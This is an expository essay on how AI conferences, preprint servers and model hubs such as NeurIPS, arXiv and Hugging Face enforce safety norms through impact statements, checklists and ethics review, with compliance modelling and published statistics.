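# Conferences, preprint servers and model hubs as enforcement points for AI safety norms

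## What these venues control and when a norm becomes binding

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) reaches the public through a small number of venues. Researchers present papers at conferences and post them on preprint servers, which make them public before or without peer review. They upload trained models to model hubs, websites where other people can download them. Each venue decides what it will publish or host and can attach conditions, such as requiring authors to describe how others might misuse a system. Journals do the same in other sciences.

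Most venues have no legal power over the people who use them. A conference cannot fine anyone, and a website that deletes a model cannot stop its maker from uploading it elsewhere. Yet researchers cut papers to nine pages, remove their names and fill in long forms because venues require it. So the lack of legal power doesn't settle whether venues could also make researchers follow safety practices.

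### Conferences, preprint servers and model hubs

In machine learning, much of the most prestigious work appears at conferences rather than in journals. One of the largest is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) invites work on subjects from computer vision to neuroscience, and a committee of volunteers organises the meeting (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors want acceptance because it is scarce and so brings them credit. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions that year, or 24.52%. Authors also wait months for a decision. For the 2026 meeting, MyHuiban, a site that lists conference dates, gives a paper deadline of 4 May and a notification date of 24 September, 143 days later.

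The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers lets organisers reject a paper without full review (a desk rejection) if it breaks the rules on format or anonymity. They can also reject it at the final decision, in extreme cases on ethical grounds alone. After the conference, they can revoke its publication status if they find that it violated the code of ethics.

A preprint server gives authors a public date stamp and an audience long before any conference reaches a decision. The main one for AI is arXiv, which Paul Ginsparg started in 1991 at Los Alamos National Laboratory and which became an independent nonprofit in July 2026 after years at Cornell University. It has nearly thirty staff, and volunteer moderators with expertise in each field screen submissions before they go public. Moderators can decline a submission, but they check only whether it is scholarly, original and on topic,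 and do not review it as a journal's referees would. Once arXiv announces a paper, the paper joins the permanent record, although arXiv can still withdraw one that broke its policies.

Model hubs offer distribution. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), a study of how these platforms police what they host, treats uploading by third parties as a hub's defining feature. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, founded in New York in 2016, whose investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts all kinds of software, including some models, while Civitai specialises in models that generate images. Hugging Face researchers quoted in the study recall that before hubs existed, developers posted models "just [...] anywhere" and other people struggled to find them. Hubs make models more visible and let users download them with one click.

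Model hubs mostly act after a model is already public. In the summer of 2022 the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded to Hugging Face GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Gorwa and Veale recount that three days after the upload the company's chief executive was still discussing conditions for keeping the model up, and that staff later blocked access completely. The block did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

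### The practices at issue

A safety norm is an expected practice meant to limit harm from AI. Four such norms matter most at these venues, and the code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook addresses each.

One norm is misuse assessment. The code calls on researchers to consider whether their technology could foreseeably injure people, and to report whether it could help someone impersonate public figures. A team that has built a voice-cloning system would discuss whether a fraudster could use it to fake a politician's phone call. Conferences have collected such discussions through impact statements and checklists. Another norm is documentation, usually through a model card, which is a structured description that accompanies a model. Hugging Face has built model cards into its site.

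Restricted release means withholding some or all of a system. The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI cited the risk of malicious use and at first published only a smaller version, then released the full model eight months later, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers. The NeurIPS code suggests a milder form for high-risk models, requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. Hubs can offer something similar through gated weights, which are model files that users can download only after accepting terms or getting approval.

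The last practice is flaw reporting. A researcher who discovers how to extract private data from a company's chatbot tells the company first and publishes after a delay. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, comes from computer security and only partly suits machine learning. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) points out that the delay exists so that someone can issue a patch, and that some dangerous results in machine learning may have no patch. It concludes that researchers should leave some work undone or unpublished.

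Some of these practices are easier for a venue to check than others. A reviewer can quickly see whether a paper discusses misuse, but needs longer to judge whether the discussion is any good. The reviewer mostly has to take the authors' word on whether they warned the company or quietly gave the full model to friends, because this happens outside the paper.

Nobody designed conferences, preprint servers or model hubs to enforce safety norms. After GPT-2 had prompted debate about release practices, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) listed what machine learning would have to borrow from fields with longer experience of hazardous work: options for release, guidelines for choosing among them, training, and a body to manage it all. The entry for that body was a question, "Who manages all of this?" OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of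 Language Models* (2019), described work on staged release and internal review with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups. The main reason to look to a conference or hub as an enforcer is that it deals with thousands of groups, while a laboratory's internal review binds only that laboratory.

### Binding without a law

Legal scholars call such rules soft law, which Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defines as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce, such as codes of conduct and professional guidelines. He calls the lack of enforcement their Achilles' heel, since the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" don't. He proposes indirect enforcement by parties who already control something people want. For example, insurers can require good practice for coverage, funders for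 grants, and journals for publication.

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should hold private parties liable for failing to disrupt misconduct. These parties can disrupt it by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to approve a client's books. AI venues have mostly taken on this role without the threat of liability. Gorwa and Veale found in 2023 that model hubs were regulating themselves without clear legal guidance. Venues that enforce norms voluntarily can also stop whenever enforcement becomes expensive or unpopular.

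Stem-cell research offers an encouraging precedent. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports that scientists in that field who want to publish in a top journal must show that they followed agreed research standards, and calls this a powerful incentive. The essay uses the case as an illustration and gives no compliance figures, so it is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how strong it is.

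A norm is *binding in effect* when people follow it because breaking it costs them something they value, whether or not a law requires it. Both halves of the definition do some work. A rule in a published policy is not binding in effect if nobody ever suffers for ignoring it, and neither is a practice that everyone would have followed anyway. Five tests help to tell whether a venue can make a norm binding in this sense:

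1. Coverage: who has to pass through the venue? A company that ships a product without writing a paper never meets a conference's rules.
2. Detection: can the venue see a breach?
3. Penalty: what does a breach cost the person who commits it?
4. Displacement: can a refused paper or model reach the public through another outlet?
5. Recall: can anyone undo a release after it has happened?

Detection depends partly on volume, which is rising. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the figure of two years before, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv capped submissions per author from 1 October, yet Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the October total at 42,000. Model hubs receive even more. Hugging Face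 (2026) counted more than 2 million public models in 2025, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) reported that public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, a net gain of more than 2,000 a day, which is too many for any staff to examine each one closely for hazards.

A model that one hub refuses looks easy to post on another. In 2023, Gorwa and Veale identified eleven platforms that accepted uploads from users. Two had no content policy, and one of those was a peer-to-peer network in no known jurisdiction. A rejected paper can be even easier to make public, because NeurIPS lets authors release it on OpenReview, the website it uses for reviewing, where it is marked as rejected. But a conference's rejection can also keep some papers off arXiv. The Decoder reported that arXiv takes review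 articles and position papers in computer science only with proof that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. arXiv also relies on other venues when it penalizes authors. CERN Courier reports that it suspends some authors and, in a number of cases, then requires work that has passed peer review elsewhere before it lifts all restrictions.

### A simple model of compliance

Simple arithmetic shows how the tests interact. Suppose publication at a venue is worth V to an author and publication at the next best outlet is worth W. If the venue refuses the paper, the author loses L = V − W. Let c be the burden on the author of complying with a safety norm, and let p be the chance that the venue both detects a breach and penalises it.

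An author who complies ends up with V − c. An author who doesn't keeps V if the breach goes unpunished and falls back to W if it doesn't, which on average comes to V − p × L. Compliance is therefore the better choice when

c < p × L

The variable p represents detection, and the penalty and the ease of displacement together determine L. Coverage determines whether the author faces this choice. Recall, which has no symbol here, affects the damage after a breach and matters most when p is low and many breaches get through.

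As an invented example, suppose complying takes 10 days of work (c) and a refusal sets the author back 60 days (L). If the chance p that a breach leads to refusal is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 60 = 3 days, so an author who cares only about time skips the work. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is 30 days and the author complies. The break-even value of p is c/L, or one in six, so the venue doesn't need to catch every breach to make complying worthwhile.

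If the paper is already on arXiv, the author has the date stamp and the readers, and a refusal takes away only the credit that acceptance would have added. Say L falls to 15 days, another invented figure. Then p = 0.5 produces an expected loss of only 7.5 days, less than the 10 days of work, so the venue would have to catch and punish more than two breaches in three. If L drops below 10 days, even punishing every breach is not enough. NeurIPS expressly permits preprints for good reasons, since authors get their date stamp and the field gets results sooner, but this also weakens whatever influence the conference has over safety practice.

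How far L falls depends on the author. A doctoral student who needs an acceptance to get a job still loses a great deal when a paper is refused, even if it is available as a preprint, while a company that mainly wants people to use its new model loses very little.

Low acceptance rates also weaken the threat. Authors often have to decide whether to do the extra work before they know if the paper is good enough, and NeurIPS rejects about three papers in four anyway. An author with average chances stands to lose the 60 days only in the quarter of cases where the paper would otherwise be accepted, which cuts the expected loss at p = 0.5 from 30 days to a little over 7. Penalties that extend beyond the single paper, such as sanctions at future conferences, raise the expected loss.

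The formula also makes authors look more calculating than they are, because it omits habit and reputation. People who have filled in the same form for five years may do so without weighing anything, and with practice the form takes less time. Reputation can encourage compliance or discourage it. Prominent researchers publicly condemned Kilcher over GPT-4chan, a penalty that no venue imposed, but the video in which he presented the model also drew tens of thousands of views, and a breach may appeal to someone who wants that attention.

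Some authors agree with the norm and would follow it even if p were zero. The survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that many could agree with a norm of restricted release. In it, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model, so most could sometimes withhold a model without breaking any duty they recognise. High compliance at a venue is therefore weak evidence of the venue's power, unless one also knows what the same authors did before the rule existed or what they do where it doesn't apply.

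## Impact statements and checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write about the social consequences of their work. It dropped the requirement a year later, so papers written with and without it can be compared. Several conferences have since moved to checklists, and researchers have tallied authors' answers.

### From a proposal to a form

In March 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues published *It's Time to Do Something*, a proposal to reduce the harms of computing by changing peer review. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) summarises the proposal as saying that researchers should discuss both the positive and negative consequences of their work in every submission. At the time, authors routinely described the benefits and left out the harms. Reviewers already mark papers down for omitting a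 comparison or a proof, so in principle they could do the same for omitted harms.

In early 2020, NeurIPS introduced a requirement that every submission contain a section on broader impact, which didn't count towards the page limit. If the work was very theoretical or general, authors could write that the discussion was not applicable. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) also notes that NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of the statement, although it asked reviewers to check that authors had adequately addressed broader impact.

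The 2021 chairs removed the compulsory section. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs had concluded from an author survey and workshop discussions that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The chairs allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use it for more results instead.

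Other conferences chose similarly soft wording. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a large computer vision conference, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main natural language processing (NLP) conferences, makes an ethical considerations section optional.

The current NeurIPS template, which *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) reproduces, warns that NeurIPS will desk-reject papers without a checklist. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification, which NeurIPS publishes with the final paper. The template says that "no" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection. As in 2025, authors don't have to include a section titled "broader impacts", but NeurIPS says they should still consider potential negative impacts.

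Under the compliance model in the previous section, these rules in effect bind authors to fill in the checklist, but mostly don't bind them to assess misuse. If an author leaves out the checklist, p is close to 1, because anyone can see that it is missing, and L is the full value of acceptance. Filling it in takes little effort by comparison, so practically everyone will do it. But an author who hasn't thought about misuse can write "no", add a sentence and submit, and p × L will be close to zero.

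Papers with obvious hazards are an exception. NeurIPS's guidance to reviewers lists failure to discuss dual-use implications (the possibility that people could use a method for harm as well as good) as an example of a clear ethics concern. Reviewers can ask for a revision or recommend rejection. A voice-cloning paper that doesn't mention fraud therefore runs some risk of this, if a reviewer notices and cares, but there is almost no such risk for a paper that proves a theorem about optimisation.

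Authors also give different answers for the same omission. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, briefly mentions a social benefit and answers "no" on broader impacts because it addresses no negative ones. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) also covers only positive impacts, but answers "N/A" on the grounds that its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. Counting only the "no" answers would therefore miss the second paper's omission.

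### Statements with and without the requirement

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. They counted any statement over 60 words as a real attempt, read the 361 shorter ones by hand, and classified 185 papers (10%) as opting out. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The mean length was 169 words. The shortest statement was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

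Length is a weak measure of candour, so the same study also counted synonyms of "positive", which appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and of "negative", which appeared 3.6 times. The study describes this as a crude proxy, since a sentence about helping hospitals is positive without using any such word. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) coded 300 of the 2020 statements by theme and also found signs that negative impacts received less attention, with some authors omitting them, denying that there were any or mentioning them only briefly. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%.

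Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers from 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. This search can miss discussions that use other words, but they read a dozen of the remaining papers and found no discussion in them.

About 90% of accepted papers included some attempt at a statement in 2020, and about a third did in 2021. This is fairly strong evidence that the requirement changed what authors wrote, although the page limit and the focus on negative impacts changed in the same year, and either could have put some authors off. Still, a fall of more than 55 percentage points is hard to explain if most authors had wanted to write these passages anyway. Even among theory papers, where authors knew they could declare the section not applicable, 75% included something in 2020. Authors may have filled the section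 simply because leaving it empty under a compulsory heading would have been conspicuous.

The requirement got authors to write a paragraph but did much less to get them to reduce risks. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements from 2021, all included voluntarily. Only 26 (11%) proposed a way to mitigate a harm, and in 5 (2.2%) the authors had implemented one. Authors often placed responsibility outside their own work. In 14% of the statements they attributed the danger to malicious users, and in others they left it to practitioners, their whole subfield or future work. This is partly fair, since a team that improves image generation by two per cent can't solve deepfakes by itself. But nobody will address the harms if every team leaves them to the subfield as a whole.

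### Whether a "no" costs anything

A checklist could still influence authors if reviewers quietly marked down those who answered "no". The best data on this come from *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), which analysed a checklist of what a paper reports, such as its number of parameters, its running time and a link to its code. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit, and reviewers could see the answers. The data cover 10,405 submissions to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021, including rejected papers, which most studies of this kind lack.

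Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. The answers themselves may not have helped, because careful researchers probably both report more and write better papers. The difference was small for any single item, with acceptance rates 0.9 percentage points above average for papers that answered "yes" and 0.7 points below average for those that answered "no".

Papers that answered "yes" to everything were accepted less often than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors clicked through the form without reading it, and they infer that reviewers judged the papers and not the checklists. Reviewers should do this, but it also means that the form itself had little influence. Serious omissions did not always prevent acceptance. Of the papers that collected new data but neither released the data nor described how they had collected it, 28.9%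 were accepted, compared with 39.4% of all papers in the analysis.

### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

NLP conferences later replaced this form with a broader one, the Responsible NLP Checklist, which adds questions about risks, privacy, human participants and the use of AI assistants. EMNLP, one of the field's largest conferences, published the completed checklists for all the papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, the largest study so far of how authors fill in such a form.

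The dataset covers 3,214 checklists, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second tier for papers with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive evaluation. Each checklist has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers. A language model extracted the answers from the PDFs. A hand check of 2,911 items found three errors, so the extraction looks reliable, but interpreting the answers is harder than extracting them.

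The headline result, that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, comes from the mandatory question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" An author who answers "no" is reporting that the paper doesn't discuss risks, not that the work has none. The author might leave them out because they are well known or because space ran out. Jinnath and Zhao nevertheless describe people who answered "no" as claiming that their work carries no risks.

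Most of the 53% probably answered "N/A" rather than "no". The study counts 223 "no" answers with a justification field on this question, about 12% of main-track papers, which suggests that about 40% chose "N/A". The form encourages this by requiring a justification for "no" but not for "N/A". "N/A" might be the right answer for a paper on parsing medieval Latin, but Jinnath and Zhao would disagree, since they hold that every model inherits risks from the models it builds on.

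Jinnath and Zhao found that some papers answered "yes" to the question about discussing risks but pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. They didn't measure how common this was, so the 47% or so that answered "yes" is best read as an upper limit on the share that discussed risks. About half of the accepted papers didn't claim to discuss risks, even though the question was mandatory and the conference was going to publish the answers. Whatever the authors' reasons, the checklist has not made that discussion binding.

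Jinnath and Zhao also classed 44.9% of the 2,074 justifications for a "no" in the main track as inadequate because they were empty or had at most ten words. Only 213 were empty. The other 721 were short, and a short answer can be good. An appendix to the study gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation for a "no", but it has eight words, so the study's rule would class it as inadequate. They acknowledge that word count is a basic measure and suggest that people read the justifications instead.

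The empty fields are better evidence of indifference. The question on risks had the highest blank rate, 17.1%, compared with 3.1% for the question about AI assistants. But 17.1% of 223 is only about 38 papers, or 2% of the main track. These papers were accepted without a sentence that the rules required.

The study also looked for checklists that contradict themselves, where an author says, for example, that the paper neither used nor created any code, data or models, and then says that it documents them. The abstract gives the rate as 6% of all checklists, but the text reports 281 main-track papers, or 15.5%, and 18.1% in Findings. Those two rates combine to nearly 17%, so 6% can't be the share of all checklists. The 15.5% is the figure to use, because a breakdown by section supports it, while the study gives no calculation for the 6%.

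These contradictions are better evidence about the venue than about the authors. Many are probably slips by tired people on deadline day, but a simple script could find every one of them, and the conference accepted all 281 papers. If the conference doesn't stop checklists that contradict themselves, it probably doesn't regularly compare checklists with papers either. In the model's terms, p is very low even for breaches that would take almost no effort to detect.

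Jinnath and Zhao propose that the form disable questions that no longer apply, reject empty justifications and set a minimum word count. They also propose that reviewers look harder at papers that don't discuss risks. The first two changes are easy to implement and would clean up the data. A minimum word count would mostly make answers longer without adding substance. Only closer review would give authors more reason to discuss risks, but it would take reviewers' time, which conferences are short of.

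### Why code sharing is different

Checklists have a better record in other fields. In medicine, researchers found that CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, made reports more complete, and that the World Health Organization's surgical checklist significantly reduced complications and deaths. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites both as precedents for the programme NeurIPS ran in 2019. The programme included a reproducibility checklist, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a policy on sharing code. The policy did not require code. NeurIPS said it expected code only for accepted papers, and only by the deadline for the final version.

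About 40% of authors said they had supplied code when they first submitted. By the final version, 74.4% of papers linked to it, according to figures that Magnusson and colleagues quote. Part of this rise is selection, because the second figure covers only accepted papers. The comparison is fairer at ICML, another large machine learning conference with a code policy that year, where 43% of accepted papers had code at submission and 64% had it in the final version. Some of those authors would have released their code after acceptance anyway, and neither conference had a comparison group without a policy. Pineau and colleagues also describe a growing trend towards sharing. The evidence suggests that the policies helped, but it doesn't show by how much.

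The NLP checklist may have had a similar effect. Magnusson and colleagues compared checklist answers with hand-checked papers from before its introduction and found more reporting of hyperparameters (the settings that researchers choose before training), efficiency and summary statistics. But the later figures are self-reported, and authors tend to describe their own papers generously. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of the claims to have supplied code. Generous answers could account for some of the apparent improvement. Reporting also seems to have levelled off after the first gains.

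Code is a good subject for a checklist because a reviewer can open a link and see whether anything is there, which is what made the 71.5% figure possible. Of the 5,298 reviews that noted the presence of code, 2,255 reported looking at it and 1,315 found it useful. After publication anyone can repeat the check, and graduate students who can't get the code to run often complain in public. Sharing code also brings authors users and citations, so many have reasons to do it that don't depend on the conference.

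Predictions about a paper's social effects have none of these advantages. A reviewer who reads that a method is unlikely to help stalkers has no facts yet that could prove the statement wrong. If it turns out to be wrong five years later, the paper has long been published and its author has moved on. Such predictions are also hard to make, because people can apply one general technique in hundreds of ways and most computer scientists have no training in tracing social effects. Prunkl and colleagues point out that even the experts on boards that approve research on human subjects reach widely varying judgements, though they consider a much narrower set of harms.

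In an earlier experiment, applicants for British nanoscience grants had to list the risks of their projects. Most named minor risks, such as those to laboratory safety. Very few addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said that they lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which few authors can arrange in the week before a paper deadline.

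The success with code therefore transfers best to safety norms that produce something a reviewer can inspect, such as a model card or a licence that restricts use. But openness, the practice that checklists have most visibly promoted, conflicts with restricted release. A reviewer who rewards a link to a full set of model weights may be rewarding a release that someone assessing misuse would have advised against.

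Language models could reduce the work that some checks require. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 of an assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers before submission. Authors volunteered 234 papers. In the follow-up survey, over 70% found the tool useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. Their main complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52 reported issues) and excessive strictness (14). These were volunteers reporting their intentions, so the trial is weak evidence of what reluctant authors would do. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the error rate of a 2024 system is a poor guide to how accurate such a tool would be today.

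An assistant like this could catch a "yes" that points to the wrong section, and a conference that ran it on every submission would raise p for false answers with little effort. It would do less to encourage foresight, because authors can use the same technology to write their answers. The tool ConfReady already helps them draft checklist responses. When authors can generate a fluent paragraph on societal risk in ten seconds, a reviewer can infer almost nothing from it about whether anyone thought about the risk.

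### Reflection as the purpose

Some defenders of impact statements would say that these counts miss the point, because the statements are meant to make researchers think and can do so even if no reviewer enforces them. Prunkl and colleagues, who make the fullest version of this case, argue that researchers know the technical limits of their work better than anyone and can spot some problems years before regulators do. Researchers who have to write about impacts repeatedly might choose different projects. Their statements, read together, would also show policymakers where the field agrees and disagrees about risks. Prunkl and colleagues also warn that the exercise could teach researchers to treat ethics as a box to tick at the end.

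Some evidence suggests that impact statements prompt reflection. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of NeurIPS 2020 authors in which some supporters of the requirement said that the thinking was the most valuable part, and 16% of respondents sought outside help with their statement. The team behind GPT-3 included people whose main contribution was to analyse misuse, fairness and energy use. But in the survey, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Two hours may be enough to notice a problem but is rarely enough to do anything about it, especially as authors usually write the statement when the research is finished and the deadline is close. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, dropped a similar requirement from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

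The defence that impact statements prompt reflection is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. If that reflection affects research, authors who had to write a statement should later be more likely than similar authors who didn't to add safeguards, hold back a risky component or drop a line of work. Their later statements should also become more specific to the paper and rely less on generic concerns about bias and privacy. Surveys can't settle this, because people who have just written a paragraph on ethics are inclined to say that it was worthwhile.

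A randomised trial could test whether writing a full impact statement changes what authors release. A conference might ask half of its authors for a full statement when they register an abstract, ask the other half only for the checklist, and then compare what the two groups release over the next two years. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, with approval from an ethics board, so it could adapt existing procedures. The trial would need a large sample, because only 2.2% of the 2021 statements that Liu and colleagues read described a safeguard that the authors had put in place.

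## Ethics review of flagged papers

Ethics review brings outside judgement to work that authors otherwise assess themselves on a checklist. A reviewer who sees a possible ethical problem flags the submission for ethics review, and people with relevant expertise then examine it. NeurIPS piloted the procedure in 2020, and other large AI conferences have their own versions. A flag can lead the conference to reject the paper, which a "no" on a checklist almost never does.

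### The procedure at NeurIPS in 2026

NeurIPS's 2026 review form included a question on ethical concerns. Reviewers with no or very minor concerns ticked the first box. If they saw a clear breach, such as a paper on making autonomous weapons deadlier, they described it in their review and didn't need an expert. If they were unsure, they could request an ethics review by ticking one or more of eight areas, including safety and security, human rights, and deception and harassment. NeurIPS asked reviewers who flagged a paper not to lower its score as well, because a flag already meant that the concern would justify rejection if it proved correct.

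Volunteer ethics reviewers then advised on up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) describes their job as confirming or rejecting the first reviewer's concern and suggesting ways to reduce the risk, though authors don't have to eliminate it. Authors could read the comments and reply, but they could only promise changes because NeurIPS did not let them upload a revised paper during this period.

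The programme committee alone decided what to accept. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) described ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". It added that the committee may, in rare situations, reject a paper that grossly violates the code, and that authors in past cases were given guidance and invited to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and authors can choose to publish their ethics reviews only if their paper is accepted. This protects authors from mistaken accusations, but it also means that a flag does little harm to their reputations and mainly puts acceptance at risk.

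### What the Code of Ethics forbids and what it advises

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, adopted in 2023, has few outright prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. The weapons rule is narrow because it depends on the goal of the research. A team that improves how drones track moving vehicles could submit the work as computer vision, and a reviewer would struggle to show that its primary goal was to make weapons more lethal.

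Most of the NeurIPS code's content on AI safety is advice, including its passages on foreseeable injury and on safeguards for high-risk models. Under the code, researchers should also consider whether applications of their work could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents, and should recommend or build protections if so. Authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's procedure for responsible disclosure. NeurIPS presents the items on safeguards and disclosure as proposed actions, but it also says the code sets out practices that authors must adopt. A reviewer who wanted to reject a paper over a model without safeguards and authors defending the paper could therefore both cite the code.

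NeurIPS reserves the right to remove violators from the reviewing system, revoke a paper's publication status, share identities with sister conferences, inform home institutions and impose sanctions at future meetings. It seems to have copied this list from its penalties for authors and reviewers who collude, since the two closely match and this one still refers to "the colluding parties". In their accounts of ethics review from 2020 to 2022, the organisers report rejections and conditional acceptances, but none of these heavier penalties.

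### How often a flag changes the outcome

In 2020, NeurIPS sent a flagged paper to its 22 ethics reviewers only if the technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers qualified. According to the chairs' statement, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), the conference rejected four for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset.

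The following year, NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, however weak it was technically. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs rejected one because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, was more selective about which flagged papers got a full ethics review. In 2023 its programme chairs screened 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. ICLR prioritised papers with average scores above 4.5 out of 10. It reports that it accepted five flagged papers conditionally, and either accepted the others after clarification or rejected them on technical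 merit.

| Meeting | Papers considered | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 forwarded | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 flagged | 8 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 flagged | 5 | none reported |

In 2021, NeurIPS rejected only one of 265 flagged papers on ethics grounds, but that figure understates the effect of ethics review because most of those papers would have been rejected anyway. The conference accepted 16% of them, or about 42. Eight of these acceptances were conditional, so ethics review forced changes in roughly one in five of the flagged papers that were good enough to get in. All eight papers met their conditions. Authors this close to acceptance have a lot to lose, so the norm is effectively binding on them.

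For the other papers, the ethics reviews were advice. Liu and colleagues note that NeurIPS verified changes before acceptance only when acceptance was conditional. They read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers, including every accepted paper that underwent ethics review. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, and 6.3% recommended removing something, such as an example attack or an experiment on predicting attractiveness. Just over a quarter recommended steps to mitigate harm. Some ethics reviewers also declined to blame a single paper for concerns that applied to its whole field. One agreed that people could misuse a method for generating images, but didn't think this ruled out acceptance, because the concern wasn't unique to that method.

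### Which papers get flagged

Reviewers often disagree about which papers deserve a flag. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one of their reviewers. NeurIPS also sent each of 882 submissions to two independent committees that year. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags weren't random. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 14% of the time.

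Committees also disagree about the quality of papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found from the same experiment that the two committees made different recommendations on 23% of papers.

Ethics reviewers were only slightly more consistent. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an issue in 39%, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%.

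Many flags were mistakes. In 2021, some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked how the results were presented. Others reported plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as an ethics issue. (The ICML 2026 form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), still lists it.) *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track were flagged without a category. The organisers read all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Natural language processing conferences also get poor flags. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that most flags lack the required justification, and that many reviewers flag papers merely for not having an optional ethics section.

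Reviewers also miss papers they should flag. In 2021 and 2022, NeurIPS organisers used keyword searches to find overlooked work on surveillance and on generating faces or other biometric data. In 2021 they also searched for datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons.

A dataset gives reviewers something more concrete to examine than a general method does. In the 2022 track for datasets and benchmarks, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers. They judged 25 of these serious and four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

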